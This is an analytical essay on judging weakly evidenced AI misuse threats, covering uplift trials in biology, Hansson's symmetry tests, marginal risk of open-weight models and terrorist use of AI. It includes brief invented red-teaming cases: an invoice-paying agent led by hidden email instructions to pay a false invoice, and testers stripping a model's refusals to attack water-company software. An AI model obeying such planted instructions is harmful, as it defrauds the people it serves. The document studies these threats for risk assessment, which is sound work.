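| Success by the intended kind of user | People like the expected attackers can do it, at a rate the test can estimate | Whether any of them wants to, and how defenders would adapt |

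The invented town whose finance office lets an AI agent pay small invoices shows how these kinds of evidence differ. The theoretical argument is that the agent reads emails from strangers and may obey instructions in them. A tester might then show separately that the agent follows instructions hidden in a document and that it pays any invoice under 1,000 dollars. In a proof of concept, a security researcher gets a private copy of the agent to pay one false invoice, perhaps on the two-hundredth try. A complete run would add the town's spam filter, its bank and the clerk who reads the weekly statement. Finally, the town could hire someone with an ordinary fraudster's skills and budget to attempt the fraud without being told how the researcher did it.

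Success low on the ladder tends to overstate the real danger, partly because failures multiply. If a harm takes five steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of completing each, the chance of completing all five is

0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

or 8%, if the steps are independent. (They seldom are. Someone who is good at the first step will probably be good at the second, and an attacker can often try again, so the true figure may be higher.) Tests also leave out obstacles that matter. Nobody in a laboratory has to buy equipment without arousing suspicion, or stop if the police call. Testers know that a solution probably exists, which is a considerable help in finding one.

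The order is only a guide, because a study can have the right users but the wrong task. One study might have real novices attempt single steps while another has experts carry out a complete run, and it isn't obvious which an analyst would learn more from. Recording the task, setting and user separately is better than giving each study one grade.

### Verified, falsified and merely conceivable

For threats that have not reached the first practical test, an analyst can use a coarser grading by the philosopher Gregor Betz. *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (Betz 2016) describes a possibility as *verified* when somebody has shown that it is consistent with what is known, *falsified* when somebody has shown that it is inconsistent, and merely conceivable when nobody has shown either. A verified possibility may still be very unlikely, but a falsified one will not happen, provided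 that the knowledge used to rule it out is correct.

Betz's examples come from physics and climate science. Before the Large Hadron Collider started, some people feared that its particle collisions could destroy the Earth. Physicists' best-known reply, made in safety reviews that Betz cites, was that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth with at least as much energy for billions of years. This argument tries to falsify the threat using established knowledge rather than the absence of past accidents at colliders.

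He also cites work by Hansen and colleagues on the "runaway greenhouse", in which warming feeds on itself. They distinguished several versions of the scenario and concluded that they could robustly rule out only the most extreme. The original scenario was too vague to assess, and much talk of AI catastrophe must likewise be split into specific scenarios before anyone can test it. His example of future sea-level rise shows that a loose limit on what is possible can be easier to defend than a tight one. A rise of 500 metres is impossible because the ice on land does not hold enough water, but an argument for a limit of one or two metres has to rest on much more disputable science.

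When we infer that a future climate is possible because a climate model produces it, we assume that the model is adequate for showing what is possible in the real climate system. Betz points out that this assumption is far from trivial. A test environment for AI is also a model. When an agent pays a false invoice in a copy of the town's office, the test shows that this can happen in the copy, but somebody still has to argue that the real office is similar enough.

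A failed red-teaming exercise, by contrast, leaves a threat merely conceivable. To falsify the threat, the town needs a reason it could not happen, such as a bank account that can send money only to a fixed list of suppliers. Betz notes Hansson's warning that, without probabilities, where people draw the line between possible and impossible can affect a decision as much as the rule they use to make it.

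### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the most thorough public test of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work in biology. The study, run in the summer of 2025, randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

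Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance to use completion of the three core tasks as their main measure. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

Because so few people had finished, the researchers pooled the data from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Their statistical model gave a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). That range includes 1, which means no effect, and lower values, which mean AI makes success less likely. The model gave a probability of about 85% that AI helped at all. The researchers planned this analysis only after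 seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

The trial does not rule out a risk. The researchers designed it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. Two more finishers in the AI group would have put it ahead, and that group also got further at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Elicitation was probably poor, since 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. The trial did not include trained biologists, who may gain more from AI than beginners do.

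The trial did not demonstrate a risk either. The interval is consistent with AI having no effect, and participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory that they did not have to set up or supply. They never combined the tasks, some of which were simplified, into one project. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model. Since five people finished without AI, a few successes in the AI group would not have been evidence of uplift.

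One of the organisers, writing for the AI testing group METR (2026), reports that the result surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. He also thinks it settled an earlier disagreement about how well novices do unaided, which gives later trials a baseline. But he says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effects in the real world.

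A later reanalysis complicates the common explanation for the low success rate, which is that participants lacked *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to get from text. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks, which began with planning on a computer. The original analysis suggested that 56 participants had planned correctly and only 12 of them had then succeeded at the bench, a rate of 21%. The reanalysis found that the models had often given bad advice and that, judging by what participants used in their last attempt, only 29 had a workable plan, which raises the rate to 41%.

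That 41% is a best case, because the people who planned well may also have been the most able in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions. If so, repeating the trial could show more uplift, though better advice on a planning step is not evidence of how many beginners would finish the whole task.

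*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence, since the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. The argument draws on long laboratory experience, which is useful, but it is still expert judgement. The trial gives reasons to be wary of expert judgement in both directions, because beginners did far worse than expected on some tasks and much better than expected on one that people had thought would depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

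### Tests on a computer and decisions about release

AI has helped novices much more in tests that involve no physical work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert comparison. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. This is a reasonable reading, but the two experiments had different participants and tasks, and the study by Zhang and colleagues had only 57 participants, 47 of whom typically did a single task each.

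Having people write attack plans is a test that falls between asking questions and having people do physical work. In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues had non-experts write plans with public tools or with an AI model, and had some people revise an earlier plan with the model's help. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The model's instructions sometimes earned ratings equal to an expert's, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks. Good instructions provide uplift only if people can't get as far without them. Amazon used the results to help decide on safeguards and release.

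In 2024, Anthropic found no evidence that its model helped people with basic biology procedures. In a later test, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons. According to Último Segundo, those using Claude Opus 4 scored higher and made fewer serious errors than those with only the internet. Anthropic added safeguards in 2025, after these tests. It was concerned that the model could help people with basic scientific training acquire such weapons.

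The two companies' rules require different standards of proof. Gupta and colleagues looked for confirmed uplift, whereas Anthropic added protections because it could not rule uplift out. The laboratory trial found no significant effect, so it would not trigger the first rule, but its interval runs up to 2.62, so it could well trigger the second. Better experiments would narrow the interval, but they are slow. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, and METR notes that developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release.

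Even a clear finding of uplift would not imply a proportional increase in risk. In a companion study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

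## Deciding which bare possibilities deserve attention

A trial like the one with 153 beginners takes months, and nobody can run one for every imagined harm, so analysts have to decide which untested possibilities are worth the effort. They can't decide on possibility alone, because people can claim that "A can lead to B" about any action. Raising officials' pensions could set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, and so could leaving pensions as they are. Hansson attributes this to the chaotic nature of causation, which lets anyone link almost any human action to an extreme consequence, good or bad.

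A mere possibility argument bases a decision solely on the claim that something could happen. It has a negative and a positive form, and Hansson drew examples of both from the nanotechnology debate.

| Part | Negative form | Positive form |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | A can lead to B | A can lead to B |
| Second premise | B should not happen | B should happen |
| Conclusion | So nobody should do A | So somebody should do A |
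| Example of A | Developing nanotechnology | Developing nanotechnology |
| Example of B | New means of mind control | Devices that clear plaque from arteries |

Beckers, in *AAAI*, describes two similar arguments about AI. The first is that the mere possibility of an AI causing extreme human suffering warrants serious consideration, even if it is very unlikely. The second is that the same holds for the possibility of humanity causing an AI to suffer. Both conclude only that the possibility deserves consideration, which is easier to defend than a ban. But considering one possibility still takes time that a team could spend on another.

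Some arguments from mere possibility are good. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him to stop because it might be loaded. He should stop, even though nobody has any reason to think it is. Someone might also argue that research on tiny devices that would carry drugs to the right organ should stop, because the devices might prove toxic after many years of use. This argument is much weaker. The devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do, so patients could lose a great deal if the research stopped, whereas the visitor gives up nothing by putting the pistol down.

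When a probability estimate is available, the argument can move beyond mere possibility. Hansson gives the example of a smoker who hears that cigarettes can kill him and replies that the newspapers say the same of eggs and milk. The answer is that the dangers of those foods are uncertain, while about half of smokers die early. Analysts of poorly evidenced threats seldom have a figure like that.

Without a method for choosing among bare possibilities, analysts may consider only those that somebody has already put to them, or notice only those that suit the view they started with. Hansson's two tests counter both mistakes by making analysts search for rival possibilities.

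### The test of alternative effects

In this test, the analyst looks for an opposite effect of the same action. An argument against A fails if there is some good effect, B′, for which both of these hold:

- If people do A, B′ is no less plausible than the harm B.
- Bringing about B′ is at least as urgent as preventing B.

When an argument against a technology rests on a bare possibility of harm, an analyst can test it by looking for a possible benefit, and can test an argument in favour by looking for a possible harm. Suppose someone opposes nanotechnology because it might produce brain implants that control behaviour. The same technology might produce implants that restore movement and sensation to disabled people, so the opponent has to explain why the first possibility should count for more.

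Hansson's longer example is one critic's fear that armies would attack with flying robots the size of insects. If engineers can build such robots, armies could just as well use them to gather intelligence. The robots might then prevent wars, assuming that countries with reliable intelligence about each other are less likely to fight. Hansson admits that this assumption is disputable, but so is the critic's assumption that better weapons make war more likely or more destructive. The critic can reply that terrorists might use the robots too, and the other side can answer that intelligence robots would leave terrorists with fewer places to hide.

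Hansson doesn't settle the dispute, and thinks the test's main benefit is the careful analysis it prompts. In this exchange, each side had to state an assumption about what causes wars that neither had mentioned at first. Even when the test clearly shows that the good effect and the harm are equally urgent, this only defeats the argument against A and doesn't give a reason to do A.

### The test of alternative causes

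The second test concerns what happens if people don't do A. If the harm is just as plausible without A, avoiding A gives no protection against it. The argument also fails if avoiding A could just as plausibly lead to a different harm that is at least as urgent to prevent.

Some critics opposed nanotechnology because it could create a "nano divide" between people who have access to it and people who don't. Hansson points out that large divides already exist in sanitation, food technology, medicine and computing, and that we can expect the same of any useful new technology. One way to spot such an unspecific argument is to substitute another technology and see whether the argument works just as well. A "battery divide" or a "vaccine divide" is as easy to imagine as a nano divide.

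The test also applies to promised benefits. Some supporters of nanotechnology said it could provide cheap desalination. Since nobody knew whether that would come from nanotechnology, biotechnology or something else, the prospect was a reason to fund research in general but not nanotechnology in particular.

A harm that fails this test can still be important. Unequal access to technology might be among the worst effects of technical progress, but the test shows that stopping nanotechnology is a poor way to deal with it, and that a policy on who gets access to new technologies might work better.

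### Releasing a model's weights

The crudest argument against releasing a model's weights is that release could enable a catastrophe, so the developer should keep the weights private.

This argument fails both tests. Somebody might use the same weights to prevent a catastrophe, for instance by finding a dangerous software flaw before an attacker does, and the argument gives no reason to think this is less plausible than the harm. Even if the developer keeps the weights private, a catastrophe could still come from a criminal who tricks the hosted version, a thief who copies the weights, or a rival's model.

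An invented case shows what would make the argument better. Suppose that a developer's testers remove a model's refusals and get it to break into the control software that small water companies use. No model already available for download can do this, and the companies take about a year to install a fix. The developer's hosted version blocks such requests, but anyone with the weights could remove the blocks, and the developer could not recall the copies. The argument is now that releasing the weights could let many more people interfere with water supplies during the year before the fixes are in place.

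Defenders could use the model to find the same flaws, but they don't need the weights for that, because the developer can let them use the hosted version under supervision. Finding flaws faster also does little good while the companies still need a year to fix them. Researchers would gain other things from the weights, such as being able to study how the model works, but a supporter of release would have to argue that this is as urgent as protecting the water. On the evidence so far, the argument against release passes the test of alternative effects.

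The argument also passes the test of alternative causes, but only for a while. If Casper's estimate of a six-month lag for open models is right, attackers will soon be able to download a comparable model whatever this developer does, and keeping the weights private will no longer protect anyone. The argument therefore supports delaying release by roughly six months, which would cover half the time the water companies need, but it doesn't support keeping the weights private permanently.

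The sharper argument survives because it includes facts about what the model can do, how fast the companies make repairs and what rival models can do. Betz, in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, calls symmetry arguments weak and preliminary because fuller considerations will make them obsolete, but he suggests that people may use them as a rough start for building stronger arguments. That seems true of the water case, where the tests showed what the crude argument lacked and most of the later work was fact-finding. The likelihood of an attack on a water company is still unknown, but the possibility deserves further study.

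### Marks of a serious possibility

An argument can survive both tests and still concern something minor. Hansson's *Decision making under great uncertainty* (1996) gives criteria for judging how seriously to take consequences that are largely unknown, and he later recommended them for mere possibility arguments too. They include three marks of a serious case:

- *Novelty.* Unknown effects come mainly from things that nobody has tried. Putting a new chemical into the stratosphere is novel in a way that raising pensions is not.
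- *No limits in space or time.* A possibility is more worrying if nothing confines its effects. A pesticide that doesn't break down can end up far from the field where a farmer sprayed it, and stay there for decades.
- *Interference with a complex system in balance.* An ecosystem, the atmosphere or an economy may never return to its earlier state after a major disturbance.

Released weights have the second mark, because copies can spread anywhere and last indefinitely. The town with the invoice-paying agent can lose only the money in its account, although total losses could be larger if other towns use the same agent. An engineered virus that spreads between people would have the second and third marks, and probably the first.

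Hansson gives no scale for the marks, so two analysts could disagree about whether a new language model is a real novelty or just another piece of software. Novelty is also a poor way to rank AI threats, since nearly all of them involve something new. The absence of limits separates them better and is easier to check. An analyst can find out whether a developer can withdraw a system, how many people use it and whether anything limits the damage.

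### The five-step procedure

In 2011, Hansson combined the tests and the marks in a procedure with five steps:

1. Search for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Evaluate them scientifically, which may refute some and make others more specific.
3. Apply the two symmetry tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are, using the three marks.
5. Use *hypothetical retrospection* to find a course of action that people will be able to defend afterwards.

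The second step can prevent a lot of argument. In 1969, the journal *Nature* printed a letter warning scientists not to produce "polywater", a supposed new form of water, because it might turn ordinary water into more of itself and destroy all life on Earth. Researchers soon showed that polywater did not exist. If they had heeded the warning, nobody would have repeated the experiments, and people might still be afraid of it.

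An experiment is a sensible way to test such a fear only if it can't cause the disaster. The physicists who built the first nuclear bomb worried that it might start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere, and they relied on calculation to convince themselves that it would not. Red-teamers face a mild version of this problem when they fine-tune a model.

The experts who carry out the second step can also be wrong. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson remarks that the possibility of expert error may be the dominant part of a complex technology's risk for a layperson. A refutation should therefore reassure people more or less depending on the experts' track record in that field. The 2025 laboratory trial showed that their record in biology is mixed.

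### Looking back from imagined futures

In hypothetical retrospection, decision-makers imagine several futures that could follow from each of their options. From each future they look back and ask whether the decision was defensible given what they knew when they made it, regardless of how it turned out. In the water case, the developer might reach these judgements.

| Decision | If someone attacks a water company | If nobody does |
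|---|---|---|
| Release now | Hard to defend, because the developer knew what its model could do and could have waited | Still hard to defend to the companies it exposed |
| Wait six months | Defensible, because release would have made an attack easier | Defensible, unless researchers lost a great deal by waiting |
| Never release | Defensible, for the same reason | Hard to defend once people could download similar models |

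Waiting is the only decision the developer could probably defend in both futures. This would change if, say, medical researchers urgently needed the weights. Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi's *Introduction* counts hypothetical retrospection among the most relevant methods for severe uncertainty. Betz regards robust decision analysis, which compares how options perform across many possible futures, as a systematic form of this method.

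The method has weaknesses. Its results depend on which futures people think to include, and a terrible enough future can make any option look indefensible. The developer and the people whose water stops may disagree about what counts as a good defence. Officials who expect to have to defend themselves may also prefer whatever looks best on paper, such as commissioning another review.

### Whether plausibility is probability under another name

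Both tests require analysts to claim that one effect is "not less plausible" than another, which sounds like a comparison of probabilities. Analysts who could make that comparison would hardly need arguments from mere possibility.

Hansson replies that the claim can be true in two ways. One effect may be at least as plausible as the other, or people may be unable to tell which is more plausible. In the second case, nobody has compared probabilities. He included the condition to stop people from using a bare possibility to offset real information about likelihood. For example, a smoker can't offset the statistics on early death by pointing out that stepping outside for a cigarette might one day save him from a fire.

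The reply shows that the tests can work without numbers. But it also means that the less an analyst knows, the more arguments the tests will defeat. Someone who knows nothing about biology can't tell whether a particular model is more likely to help with a weapon or with a vaccine, so he will treat the two as equally likely and drop a warning that a virologist would keep. This is a good reason to put scientific evaluation before the symmetry tests, as the 2011 procedure does.

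Insisting on a probability isn't always safer. Hansson's *Evaluating the Uncertainties* (2016) describes a well-known 1975 reactor safety study that predicted core damage once in every 20,000 years of reactor operation. After about 15,000 reactor-years, there had been ten such accidents, or one in every 1,500, about thirteen times the predicted rate. People who had relied on the prediction would have been more confident that reactors were safe than people who merely accepted that a meltdown could happen.

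### Dangers that nobody can specify

A more serious objection is that the tests could dismiss a real danger because nobody can describe it precisely. Hansson's own work gives the example of a proposal to replace the common earthworm with a genetically altered species that aerates the soil better. Scientists check every worry that anyone can name, such as erosion and disease, and find no problem. Hansson thinks it would still be reasonable to reject the proposal, because the worm might have some other bad effect that nobody has thought of.

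Ruling out a specific danger may do little to rule out a more general one. Someone might fear that genetic engineering will produce a modified AIDS virus that spreads like influenza, or any deadly virus that spreads that way, or some unforeseen catastrophe. Scientists could completely disprove the first fear and still have little evidence against the last.

The earthworm argument passes the test of alternative causes, even though the harm is unspecified. Releasing the new worm creates far more uncertainty than leaving the old one alone, whereas raising pensions and not raising them are about equally uncertain. A danger can therefore be clearly tied to one option even when its effect is unknown. By this standard, a general worry about giving an AI system control of a power grid deserves attention, because keeping human operators leaves much less unknown, but a general worry about using the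 same system to sort holiday photographs does not.

The tests work less well for harms that many people could cause. Suppose ten companies are each about to release a similarly dangerous model. Each can correctly say that the harm would be just as plausible if it held back, because the other nine will release theirs. The argument against release then fails the test of alternative causes for each company, and all ten release their models. If a government applies the same test to a rule covering all ten, the argument passes, because the harm is much less plausible if no company releases its model. An analyst should therefore ask who is making the decision before applying the test, and repeat it for anyone who could act on behalf of the whole group.

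People who dismiss dangers also need to meet the standard they set for others. Haggstrom (2017) makes this point against two sceptics about superintelligent AI. He invents an opponent who insists that such AI must be achievable unless someone can show a provable obstacle, and who dismisses the alternative as a "mere logical possibility". Haggstrom argues that it is equally arbitrary to favour either hypothesis in this way and put the whole burden of proof on the other side.

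*Evaluating the Uncertainties* warns against any decision rule that excludes a whole type of information, because what is irrelevant to one decision may matter to the next. "Ignore every threat without a probability" is such a rule, and so is "ignore every threat that has failed a symmetry test." It is safer to record why each possibility was set aside and what would justify reconsidering it. For example, a developer might set aside a worry about its own model because people can already download an equally capable one, but it would need to look again if its next model were more capable than any they could download.

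## Judging who could act on a threat and what stands in the way

A possibility that passes the symmetry tests still has no probability, but analysts can judge how much concern it deserves by rating the conditions that would have to hold before anyone came to harm. If the threat involves a human attacker, they consider the attacker's motive, skill and resources, the remaining obstacles, the new method's advantage over existing ones, and the defences. The resulting level of concern, such as "high" or "moderate", helps a government or company decide what to examine first, but it isn't an estimate of how often attacks will happen.

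### The National Academies framework

The main precedent comes from biology. The US Department of Defense asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government, to assess the dangers of synthetic biology, the design and alteration of living things. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), assesses each capability on four factors:

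- *Usability of the technology* is how well developed it is and how readily people can use it.
- *Usability as a weapon* is whether somebody could turn it into a weapon that works.
- *Requirements of actors* are the characteristics and resources an attacker would need.
- *Potential for mitigation* is what defenders could do, before an attack or after it.

The committee first described each capability in words, factor by factor, then compared the capabilities and sorted them into five levels of concern, from highest to minimal. Two reached the top level because the technology was easy to use, and a third because it was so new that defenders might struggle to respond. Creating an entirely new pathogen was perhaps the most frightening idea on the list, but it ranked low because the design problems were so great. The lowest-ranked capability would have needed generations of human reproduction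 to spread any harm.

A ranking like this is only relative, so the top item might be fairly safe in absolute terms, and an analyst can't compare it with a threat that was not on the list. The committee also called its results a snapshot, so for most capabilities it named the bottlenecks that held them back and the developments that might remove them. It marked the developments that commercial demand would probably drive. A bottleneck is a poor safeguard if an entire industry is trying to remove it for legitimate reasons.

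Rating the factors in words was sensible, because averaging scores can mislead. Suppose an analyst scores four conditions for an attack from 0 to 5, where 0 means the condition can't be met. One threat scores 5, 5, 5 and 0, and another scores 3 on all four. The first has the higher average, 3.75 against 3, but it can't happen until somebody removes the obstacle behind the zero. The analyst should record the first threat as "low, but high if that obstacle is removed".

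The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) later used the framework to assess AI tools for biology. It found that the tools helped most with generating ideas and designs, and did not necessarily make it easier to produce anything physical. The report said that threat models should include all four factors and distinguish capability from intent, to avoid restricting useful research unnecessarily. It also recommended an "if-then" strategy for keeping assessments current. AI models need data to learn from, so if a certain kind of dataset appears, evaluators should check whether models have gained the matching capability.

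The same kind of rating works for smaller threats. Here is how an analyst might rate three ways of stealing from the invented town whose AI agent pays invoices.

| | Hidden instructions in an email | Cloned voice of the treasurer | Tampering with the model before the town buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Money | Money | Money, but one town is a small prize |
| Skill | Moderate, and falling as people share tricks | Low | Very high |
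| Resources | An email account | A recording and a telephone | Access inside the developer |
| Remaining obstacles | The agent may ignore the text | The clerk may be suspicious | The developer's security staff |
| Advantage over ordinary fraud | Cheap to repeat in many towns | More convincing than a stranger | Little for a theft this small |
| Defences | Payment limit, bank statements | Calling the treasurer back | Few that the town controls |
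| Level of concern | High | Moderate | Low for the town, higher for the developer |

The last column shows that the rating depends on who is assessing the threat. A saboteur would have much more to gain from attacking the model's developer, which supplies thousands of customers, than from attacking one town.

### Whose skill matters

Assessors can easily rate the skill of the wrong person. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, sorts the people who might misuse a downloadable model into four tiers. Ordinary users can't alter a model but can use tricks that others have published. Skilled developers can retrain one on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to a model developer's.

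These tiers affect one another. An ordinary user can download a version whose safeguards a professional team has already removed, and so never needs the team's skill. An analyst who asks only whether a typical attacker could remove the safeguards will therefore rate the obstacle too highly. (The largest models are still expensive to run, and Tse and colleagues think this concentrates the risk from them among well-resourced actors.)

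Tse and colleagues judge the source of a threat together with the model's capability and the setting in which people use it. They weigh these three factors against society's resilience, its capacity to withstand and recover from harm, and consider a release unacceptable when the three together exceed it. So the same model could be acceptable in a country whose water companies fix software quickly and unacceptable in one where they take a year. The framework has no formula for this comparison, so two careful teams could reach different answers.

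### Marginal risk

To rate a model's advantage over existing means, analysts make the same comparison as in an uplift test, with what people could do anyway. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made this comparison the centre of the debate about open-weight models. They define *marginal risk* as the extent to which these models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond that of closed models or existing technology:

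marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it

Their assessment has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

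Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that the six were not enough by themselves to demonstrate added risk, but did not conclude that they were wrong. The exercise also helped explain why researchers disagreed so sharply. They had been analysing different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low when AI is used to find software flaws automatically. Attackers had long had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open ones. They found a considerable marginal risk in sexual imagery made without the subject's consent, which already had victims. People had been faking such pictures in Photoshop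 for years, but an open model could be retrained to depict a particular person, after which somebody with no skill could use it. The models could run on a laptop or a phone, so nobody could realistically stop them from spreading, although websites could still act against the images.

The finding on software flaws dates from February 2024 and depends on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Anyone applying it to a 2026 model should first check that assumption again. Kapoor and colleagues also note that their method doesn't weigh risks against the benefits of release and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

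The approach spread quickly. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus on judging the risks of openness by marginal risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers company safety frameworks especially valuable for risks that a new model increases beyond what existing tools allow. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open models add in practice.

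Most of the dispute since then has been about which baseline to subtract. A developer can compare its model with a world that has no modern AI, or with the most dangerous model already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers don't consistently specify which one they use. The choice can decide the result, because the second baseline makes almost any new release look harmless if a rival has already released a similar model.

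Some companies make this comparison in their safety frameworks. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists six that consider risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. One of them might weaken its protections because a competitor had released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI regards marginal risk as a sensible measure in general, and each company's reasoning may be correct on its own. But the problem is the same as with the ten companies, since each can say that holding back would make no difference.

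Small additions also accumulate. Suppose that each new model raises the risk of some attack by 10% over the model before it, and that everyone considers 10% acceptable. After eight releases the risk is

1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14

times what it was at the start, though no single release looked alarming. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers it worst for open-weight models, which developers can't recall.

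The simplest remedy is to report the risk against two baselines. Comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, shows how far total risk has risen. Comparison with the best alternative available now shows how much risk withholding this model would prevent. A government deciding whether to strengthen its defences needs the first figure, while a developer deciding about one release needs both.

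### What terrorists have done with AI

Supporters of the Islamic State began using generative AI before the organisation endorsed it. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke trace the first AI-generated propaganda images to around 2023. After the group's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated an AI-generated news bulletin about it, and others argued over whether their religion allowed such tools. In later videos, supporters blurred the artificial newsreader's face, apparently to respect a ban on depicting living beings.

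In June 2025, the magazine of the group's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan declared the use of AI a personal duty for every Muslim, then retracted the claim. Its practical advice was fairly tame, such as asking a chatbot for business ideas like selling modest clothing. Broekaert and Clarke found that, as with AI, supporters experimented with earlier technologies before the group officially approved them. An analyst would therefore learn more from supporters' conversations than from the magazine.

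There is less evidence about planning attacks. In the group's chat rooms, people suggested that a chatbot could write code for an armed drone, but Broekaert and Clarke did not see them share any such code. Austrian police arrested an 18-year-old in April 2025 and found violent fantasies and questions about explosives in his ChatGPT history, but no imminent plot. According to CSIS, investigators in India reportedly allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi learned how to make a rocket bomb from YouTube and ChatGPT. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* also cites the January 2025 explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, which law enforcement described as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device.

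These cases are good evidence of motive and AI use, but none establishes that the attacker would have failed without AI, which an analyst needs to know to judge marginal risk. The Delhi suspect allegedly also used YouTube, which beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial found more helpful than AI. Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that using AI for propaganda had enlarged the group's audience or brought in recruits.

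### Whether old habits will last

Terrorist groups tend to be conservative about weapons. If a new type of bomb fails to explode, the group has wasted scarce money and embarrassed itself, and testing the bomb beforehand can attract the police. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to CSIS. When groups do innovate, they usually adapt something already on sale. In the 1970s, the Provisional IRA built bombs with a cheap pocket timer made to remind motorists that their parking was about to expire. Al-Qaeda, by contrast, invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s and has never demonstrated a serious ability to use them.

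On this view, groups will keep choosing tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to obtain. This is a good reason to doubt that many groups will start a biological weapons programme. It gives little reason to doubt that their members will ask a chatbot how to repair a rifle, because chatbots are cheap and easy to obtain. Reliability is a better objection, since a chatbot's mistaken instructions about explosives could kill the person who follows them.

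Critics of the argument reply that groups' past preferences reflect what they were able to do at the time. A group that avoided a complicated weapon because it had no engineers might choose differently if AI could do some of the engineers' work. Ryan Brobst writes in Breaking Defense that technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failed attacks, and that easier access to information can overcome them. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed five people by his count, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, and attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics.

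The comparison is suggestive, but he chose the pair himself, and he says the Oklahoma City bombers learned partly from military training, which provides practice as well as information. CSIS agrees that AI lets less-trained people do work once reserved for experts, but notes that many attacks fail because the attacker is inexperienced or panics, and AI does not remove those causes. During the battle for Mosul, the Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse as its skilled engineers died. The disagreement is about how much of those engineers' knowledge a model could give their replacements.

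Broekaert and Clarke describe adoption in four phases: flawed experiments, gradual improvement, a breakthrough with a sharp rise in effective use, and a contest with the authorities. A group in the first phase looks much the same whether or not it will ever reach the third, so clumsy early attempts don't rule out effective use later. A group's past preferences are therefore reasonable evidence about what it will do in the next year or so, but much weaker evidence about what it will do after a skill barrier has fallen.

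Most groups have supporters they don't want to kill, so an uncontrollable epidemic would defeat their purpose. CSIS sees more danger in cults and nihilists who want mass death for its own sake. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, wanted mass death and had a number of scientists, a combination that has been rare. Suppose that 1,000 people in the world want to cause an epidemic and 1% of them, or ten people, have the skill. If AI raised the share to 5%, there would be fifty, even if nobody's motives changed. Each would still need materials, money and time, so fifty is not a forecast of the number of attacks.

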